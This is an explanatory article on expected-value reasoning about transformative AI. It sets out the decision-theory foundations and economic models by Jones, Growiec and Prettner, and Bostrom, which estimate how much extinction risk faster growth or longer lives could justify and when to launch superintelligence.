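# Expected-value reasoning about transformative AI, and the case for judging the likely outcome directly

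## What is an expected-value argument about AI, and what is the alternative?

An expected-value argument about AI is an argument about whether or when to build it. For each option, the person making the argument lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. They then argue for the option with the highest total.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), for example, assumes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The economist Charles Jones (2024) reasons similarly when he asks how long a planner should run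 a growth-boosting AI that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

The alternative is to ask which outcomes are likely, and why, and to act on those without calculating an expected value.

### Transformative AI and existential catastrophe

The term *transformative AI* comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, used it to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those revolutions remade how most people lived and worked, so a popular product or a profitable new industry falls well short. Because the definition is based on AI's effects, a system could qualify without matching people at every mental task. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is the extreme case. Muehlhauser (2019),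 in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The second part of the definition goes back at least to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which includes outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds. Humanity would survive in both cases, but the loss could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves also points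 out that humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can count.

Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe by how much expected value an event destroys, so the definition itself depends on an expected-value calculation. Readers who are wary of such calculations can use a plainer definition that she also finds reasonable, under which the event must actually cause the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. But with that definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether such a catastrophe has happened, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may yet fall.

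People in the field use *p(doom)* to mean their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a disaster. Some mean extinction, while others include lasting loss of human control. The time limits vary too, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the person giving it specifies the event and the time limit.

### The rule and a toy case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, divides the theory into three parts: a probability for each event, a utility for each consequence, and a norm for combining them. In symbols, the expected value of an act A is

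EV(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × V(o),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Half of 10 minus half of 4 makes an expected value of £3.

Probability here usually means degree of belief. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance is reporting how confident they are, not a measured frequency. Bales defends this reading on practical grounds, since people typically don't know the objective chances and so can't use them to decide. The same is true of transformative AI, which nobody has launched yet.

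*Utility* is a number for how good or desirable an outcome is. Decision theorists mostly treat it as a measure of a person's preferences, though some think it measures what is objectively better. In arguments about AI, the numbers tend to come from a moral theory or a stand-in such as years of life, and writers then speak of expected value instead of expected utility.

Suppose that building transformative AI has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Not building it is worth 50 for certain. Then

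EV(build) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90,

which beats 50, so the rule favours building. Now let the good outcome be worth 55 and leave everything else alone. Building comes to 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, which is just under 50, and the advice flips. It also flips if the good outcome stays at 100 and the catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of 0, because building then comes to 90 − 100 = −10.

The probabilities were the same in all three versions, and so was the order of the outcomes from best to worst. Only the distances between them moved. A bit of algebra shows how. Write G for the good outcome, N for not building and C for the catastrophe. Building wins when the chance of the good outcome is greater than

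(N − C) / (G − C).

That threshold is 50% with the original numbers, but it rises to about 91% if the good outcome is valued at 55, so the 90% chance is no longer high enough.

The same reasoning applies outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. Changing the values to 2, 4 and 8 keeps their order but makes leaving the umbrella at home better, 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day was hotter. A calculation about AI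 therefore depends on how much better the good future is than the present course, relative to how much worse the bad one is, and both differences are hard to quantify.

### Why expected value is the standard rule

The main support for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles:

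- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as having B for certain.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the person instead faces a chance of A or the same chance of B, with C making up the rest in both cases.

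Anyone who meets all four axioms behaves as if they had given each outcome a utility and were maximising the expected total. The continuity axiom lets us define these utilities by the gambles a person would accept. Let A be the good AI future, B the world without it and C the catastrophe. Valuing these at 100, 50 and 0 means regarding an even gamble between A and C as exactly as good as B. Valuing A at 55 instead means requiring about a 91% chance of A before taking the gamble. So, on this reading, someone who lowers A from 100 to 55 will accept less risk of catastrophe for the good future.

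One common defence of the axioms is that people who break them leave themselves open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. According to Bales, philosophers have constructed such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. This matters when one outcome is extinction, because a person who would accept no risk of extinction, however small, whatever the benefit, is breaking continuity. The worst Bales can show about such a person is that they will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the bad outcome, the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks, which looks odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

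The theorem also does not establish that years of life, or total human welfare, are the right values to put in the sum. Someone could satisfy every axiom and still think that the thousandth year of a life adds much less than the fortieth.

An older argument is that if a person takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, the average result per gamble will almost certainly settle near the expected value. If a thousand separate civilisations each faced the toy case and built, about 900 would end up with 100 and about 100 with nothing, for an average near 90. Civilisations that held back would get 50 each, so building looks like a good policy for a thousand civilisations.

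Humanity has only one civilisation, though, and it will finish with 100 or 0, never 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection for ordinary life, where people choose a career or a spouse at most a handful of times, and it is not clear why the average of many imaginary repetitions should guide a choice made once. An existential catastrophe is a harder case still, since no later rounds could make up the loss. The argument from the axioms does not depend on repetition, so the case for using expected value in a one-off gamble has to rest mostly on that argument.

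### Whose welfare goes into the sum

The values in the toy case also depend on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, the sum includes only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. On an *impersonal view*, it includes the interests of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom observes that the risk of individual death is more prominent on the first view and existential risk on the second.

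The same event can therefore be assigned very different values. If what matters is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, premature extinction is enormously bad, because it prevents all the generations that would have followed. Greaves notes that it is much less clear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction. Similarly, if AI is delayed, the deaths from old age in the meantime are a large part of the harm when only existing people count, but may be a very small part when the whole future counts.

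### Judging the outcome directly

Two people could approach the toy case differently. One multiplies the probabilities by the payoffs, gets 90 against 50, and decides to build. The other asks only what will probably happen and why.

She hears that the chance of a good outcome is 90% and asks what the figure is based on. The builders may have tested the system in conditions like those it will face and have a convincing account of why it will keep behaving as it did in the tests, or they may just be hopeful. If their reasons hold up, she concludes that building will most likely go well, that a good outcome is better than not building, and that they should build. If their reasons don't hold up, she disregards the 90%.

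This is *direct judgement*. The *main chance* is the outcome she acts on, or the few outcomes that together carry most of the probability. She still uses probability, since "most likely" is a rough probability, but she doesn't need to know the size of the values. She only needs to know that the good outcome is better than not building. Whether it is worth 100 or 55 makes no difference to her, although that change reversed the other person's answer. She gives the 10% chance of catastrophe no weight in her decision to build, even if she then takes precautions against it.

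### Three ways to set expected value aside

People who say they are setting expected value aside can mean different things that call for different replies.

They may be rejecting the rule itself. Someone can accept every number in the toy case and still deny that 90 against 50 decides the question, perhaps because a 10% chance of losing everything should count for more than a tenth as much as losing everything for certain. Others object to what the rule implies when probabilities are tiny. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares saving one life for certain with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives, and expected value favours the minute chance. *Fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than a modest good for certain. The best-known test of this view is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands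 money in return for an astronomically large but very improbable reward. One response is to round very small probabilities down to zero, which changes the rule. Another is *bounded utility*, which keeps the rule but puts an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be.

Someone who rejects an expected-value argument may instead distrust its inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no one has a sound basis for the probabilities, without objecting to the calculation itself. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. For extinction from AI, there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so in their view forecasters are left with guesses. They object to using these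 forecasts in public policy, but are content for academics and companies to keep making them. People face *deep uncertainty* when they cannot agree on the probabilities, cannot justify them, or cannot even list the outcomes. In the toy case, the threshold for building is a 50% chance of a good outcome. If the most anyone could honestly claim was that the chance lay somewhere between 40% and 95%, the calculation would not settle whether to build. Better evidence would help address this objection, but a stronger defence of the axioms would not.

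Finally, a person may accept the rule and have reasonable confidence in the numbers, but find the multiplication unnecessary because one outcome is so likely. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. Somebody who believes that doesn't need a calculation to oppose building it. The worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to this view either. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* attributes part of the trouble with Pascal's original argument for belief in God to people's poor reasoning about infinities and very small probabilities. A likely catastrophe, or even one with a 10% chance, involves neither.

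How safely a person can skip the expected-value calculation depends on the values of the outcomes as well as their probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe in the toy case is 99%, building has an expected value of 1, against 50 for the alternative. Building would come out ahead only if the good outcome were worth more than 5,000, so anyone who skips the calculation is assuming, knowingly or not, that the good outcome is worth no more than that.

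## How much extinction risk would faster growth and longer lives justify?

The toy case used invented values for the good future, the catastrophe and the world without AI. Economists can replace these with firmer values by measuring the good future in consumption and years of life, and by inferring how bad death is from what people will pay to avoid small risks of it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applied this method in two models, one about how long to run a dangerous AI and one about whether to take a single gamble on it. In both, an imaginary planner maximises everybody's expected welfare.

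### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the running-time model, an AI makes the economy grow faster but might kill everyone in any year that it runs. The symbols are:

- T: the number of years the planner runs the AI.
- g: the yearly growth of consumption per person while it runs. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × exp(gT).
- δ: the yearly risk of extinction. The chance of surviving T years is exp(−δT).
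- u(c): the utility a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death at zero.
- v(c): the worth of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility per extra unit of consumption.

Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. The planner therefore chooses T to maximize exp(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the discount rate only scale this expression, so they don't affect the best T.

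Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g, at the cost of a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c) a year. The planner should carry on while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

The run ends because v(c) rises as people get richer. They care less about another purchase and more about staying alive to enjoy what they already have.

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since typical estimates value a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. He sets g at 10%, five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

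How long that takes depends on the shape of the utility function. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For v to rise by 4 points, consumption must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is exp(−0.4), or 67%. So a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer if humanity survives. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

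Economists describe the shape with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). Log utility has γ = 1, and with a higher γ, the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility today is therefore 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by just 57%, so the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. At γ = 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

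If the yearly risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. That is already below today's 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. The log planner's best run falls from 40 years at a yearly risk of 1% to about seven years at 1.5%. Jones calls his 1% and 2% risk figures "completely made up" and says the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes both.

Under the formula, the acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, so for them the AI is worth switching on at any yearly risk below 4%, compared with about 1.7% for the average American. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said that poorer countries might tolerate more risk for this reason. He also worried that the entrepreneurs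 who design AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

The running-time model makes the AI look better than it should because its economy grows only while the AI is running. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, allowed for 2% growth without AI and spread the risk over time. In the case that changed most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer used the AI at all. When AI growth was much faster than 2%, the change made little difference.

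### A single gamble

The other model does without a yearly risk. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone immediately. Write U(with AI) for total welfare if the gamble comes off, and U(without AI) for total welfare if nobody takes it. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

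δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Calculating this cutoff doesn't require knowing the actual risk, which is needed only afterwards, to see whether it is above or below the cutoff.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which is an extreme version of what people call a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or halves, which would let people live to 200 on average. Jones gets these cutoffs:

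| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand. The planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and deaths take off another 1%, for a total of 2%. If everyone were at the utility ceiling of 7 forever, total welfare would be 7/0.02 = 350. But people are below the ceiling, and at 2% growth the shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. So U(without AI) is 350 − 25 = 325.

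Growth of 10% cuts the shortfall to about 8, which raises welfare to 342 and gives a cutoff of 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption eliminates the shortfall, which raises welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. An infinitely rich society is only slightly better off than one growing at 10%, because welfare cannot exceed 350 in either case and ordinary growth was already slowly reducing the shortfall.

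If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction to get it. This is a case of the fanaticism that Wilkinson defends. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on values of γ above 1.

### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

The ceiling limits how good one year of a person's life can be, but not how many years people live. When AI halves mortality, the combined rate of discounting and death falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the welfare of a society at the ceiling rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or about 467. Subtracting a small shortfall leaves 458, and 1 − 325/458 gives the 29% in the table.

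Most of this comes from the longer lives. With halved mortality and no extra growth, the same formula still gives a cutoff of about 26%. Jones says mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both affect how likely people are to be alive. In his August 2025 slides, he wrote, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Bostrom's 97% figure similarly comes from longer lives, because he counts years of life directly.

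Lower discounting makes the gap much wider between the extinction risk justified by wealth alone and the risk justified when people also live longer. If AI makes consumption infinite but has no effect on mortality, giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because the planner gives more weight to the extra years that future generations would live.

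The rate is negative because it is net of births, and he chose it to bring the combined rate with AI close to zero without reaching it. Welfare with AI then becomes enormous while welfare without it stays modest. In this model lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this, he gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for it.

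There are two good reasons to resist these high cutoffs. First, the planner treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse, and Jones grants that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Second, the planner must choose between this AI and no AI ever. If safety research could lower the risk, it might be better to wait and get the longer lives later, more safely. Jones leaves both delay and safety spending out of the model, and says his calculation applies once nobody can reduce the risk any further.

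The forum post made a rough attempt to include delay. Its planner could pause for six months to lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. In the other cases, delaying faster growth lost more welfare than the extra safety gained.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

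Suppose instead that somebody will build the AI whatever the planner wants. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that this was not necessarily the right amount, but standard values of life also imply that a large sacrifice can be justified. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

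Being willing to pay that much doesn't mean that paying would work, so his model includes how well the money reduces risk. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life. With these values, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is a little under 2% of income.

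The full calculation gives a much higher figure. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Counting only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the planner also cares about one future generation of the same size, the figure rises to 29.5%.

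The effectiveness of safety spending is as much a guess as the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If safety spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount falls to zero.

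The 8.1% is easy to overinterpret because it averages the answers of planners who each know how dangerous AI is and how well safety spending works. A real government would have to choose one budget without knowing either. The simulations are better evidence for the more modest claim that substantial safety spending is worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions. In the slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP.

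In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on prevention, even without counting the value of the far future.

### A much stricter answer from a similar model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also weigh faster growth against extinction, but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They assume that growth can speed up dramatically only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slower human decision-makers would hold it back. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and, in their main case, by 30% a year after one. They discount the future by 3% a year and set risk aversion at 1.5, which they consider realistic.

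With these values, the planner should develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility the cutoff is 45%, and with risk aversion of 2 it is about one in a hundred thousand. Extinction could also come later, perhaps because an AI that starts out with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if humanity has at least 196 years first.

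By contrast, the formula for a single gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* gives a cutoff of about 10% when γ is 1.5 and AI only raises growth to 10%. The gap arises mainly because the two papers value life differently. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner instead hold the level of consumption at which life has no value constant when they change risk aversion. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, which is not far from Jones's six. At risk aversion of 1.5, it is worth about 430 years, or some $17 million at $40,000 a year.

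People don't pay anywhere near that much for an extra year of life. Using the value of six in the calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept, but in both papers, more risk aversion means less tolerance for that risk.

Growiec and Prettner find that even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption is growing by 30% a year, people living on the remaining eighth would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. If the risks were only a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption a year.

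### Where people who accept the method still disagree

Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the gamble is well worth taking with almost-log utility and 10% growth, but narrowly not worth taking with γ = 2. If AI also halves mortality, the gamble becomes well worth taking even with γ = 2. On Growiec and Prettner's preferred values, it is clearly not worth taking.

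These people agree about the risk and about the rule for making decisions. They disagree about how quickly extra wealth stops mattering, whether AI would lengthen lives, how much a year of life is worth, and how much the distant future counts. Medical research could provide some evidence about longevity, but how much future people count is an ethical question that measurement can't answer. Risk aversion is hard to estimate here because economists infer it from choices over ordinary ranges of income, and nobody has had to choose between a normal life and a gamble on a world 55 times richer. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that a single number in these models sets both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to trade consumption now for consumption later, though the two need not go together.

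As Jones told SIEPR, his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. They are most useful for showing which disagreements change the decision at a given level of risk. Nearly all of them do at 5%, but far fewer do at 60%, where only a planner in the table above with almost-log utility who expects infinite consumption would still take the gamble. Anyone else would need some further reason, such as longer lives combined with very little discounting of the future.

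## When should superintelligence be launched, and for whose sake?

Jones left out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, which is the main subject of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom counts only people alive today, measures their welfare mostly in years of life, and asks which launch date would benefit them most. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds and the chance that we live in a simulation.

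Bostrom's argument starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will be fatal without it, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some writers have compared to building superintelligence.

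### Launching now or never

In his simplest model, the only options are to launch immediately or never. The 40 years that people have left without superintelligence is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years comes from assuming that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives about 1,400.

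These two figures give the 97% limit (1 − 40/1,400) below which launching raises life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 67%.

### How long to wait

The timing model adds the option of launching later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. It uses four quantities:

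- m₀: the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁: the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p₀: the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r: the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

After t years, the launch risk has fallen to p = p₀ × exp(−rt). A person alive today lives to see the launch with probability exp(−m₀t). Their remaining life expectancy is therefore

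E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)] / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the long life afterwards, which they get only if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds.

To find the best date, differentiate E(t) and set the result to zero. After cancelling common factors, this leaves

m₁ + r × p = m₀ × (1 − p).

The left side is the benefit of waiting slightly longer, which consists of a little more ordinary life and a safer launch. The right side is the cost, which is that some people die in the meantime who would have lived through a launch today. Solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

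p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to this level is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the starting risk is already below p*, the best choice is to launch at once.

With safety progress of 10% a year, p* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, and waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. A starting risk of 20% takes about eight months. At 5%, there is no reason to wait, because another year of safety work would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and 2.5% of the population would die during that year.

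The answer depends heavily on how fast safety improves:

| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

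Fast progress keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. Slow progress can also shorten it, for a grimmer reason. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a planner facing even odds of extinction launches immediately, because waiting would cost existing people more than it gained them. The longest waits come from high starting risks combined with slow progress. (Bostrom's own table has a slip here. For a 95% risk and 1% progress it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.)

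The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths worldwide in the first year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but the model spreads deaths evenly over that period, while most actually come late in it. If m₀ is 0.8% instead, p* falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is roughly a decade instead of eight months. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, and that caution applies especially to the short waits.

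### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next gives less weight to later years of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full weight, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice therefore drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

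In the timing model, if the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 10%, this discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. With 1% progress, the wait goes from zero to 29 years.

Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 11.3 years falls to 6.7. Further improvements have less and less effect, and even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34%, because a better future is also more important to reach, and waiting improves the odds of reaching it. Jones's planner, who could not wait, would in some cases accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

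When the future is much better than the present, discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If life after launch would be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year of life worth a little less than the one before. He uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value different lengths of life. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, risk aversion raises the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch risk is then about 21%.

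He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the results much, but someone with a coefficient of 0.26 is not very cautious. They would turn down the coin toss, yet would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of their remaining life. At 0.35, his most cautious setting, they would still accept a 36% chance. In the now-or-never choice without discounting, a coefficient of 0.26 lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. We don't know whether people's attitudes to ordinary lifespans carry over to a life of 1,400 years.

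### Hurrying to build it, then pausing before release

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. Until it exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress slows again after they have solved the easy problems.

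In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists and 25% a year for the next year, so it drops by nearly half in the first 16 months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

Suppose the system is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The best pause before release is then 1.3 years. It is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and five years if the starting risk is 95%.

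Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. In those cases, assuming a longer period of fast progress would lead to a longer pause. The model therefore gives good reason to pause while safety is improving quickly, but no independent evidence that this period will last months rather than years.

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the time before the system exists. In the same five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People die during those five years, and a year of safety research achieves less before the system exists than after. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then take their time releasing it.

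The model's case for hurrying depends on an assumption that may well be wrong, which is that researchers make the same rapid progress with the finished system whether they have had five years to prepare or none. If they need those years to develop the tests and methods they will use on it, skipping them does more harm than the model implies.

Developers also have to be able to pause at the end. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since this requires no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he says such leads are only a few months, which would not cover a pause of 1.3 years. A developer who hurried and then could not pause would take on the extra risk without the safety gains meant to justify it.

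Bostrom is wary of other ways to pause. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or require enforcement that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom doesn't estimate the likelihood of any of these dangers, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully more than evidence that pausing would be worse than carrying on.

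### Letting test results decide

A planner who can test the system doesn't have to choose a launch date in advance. In the testing model, the system's initial risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five. These tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

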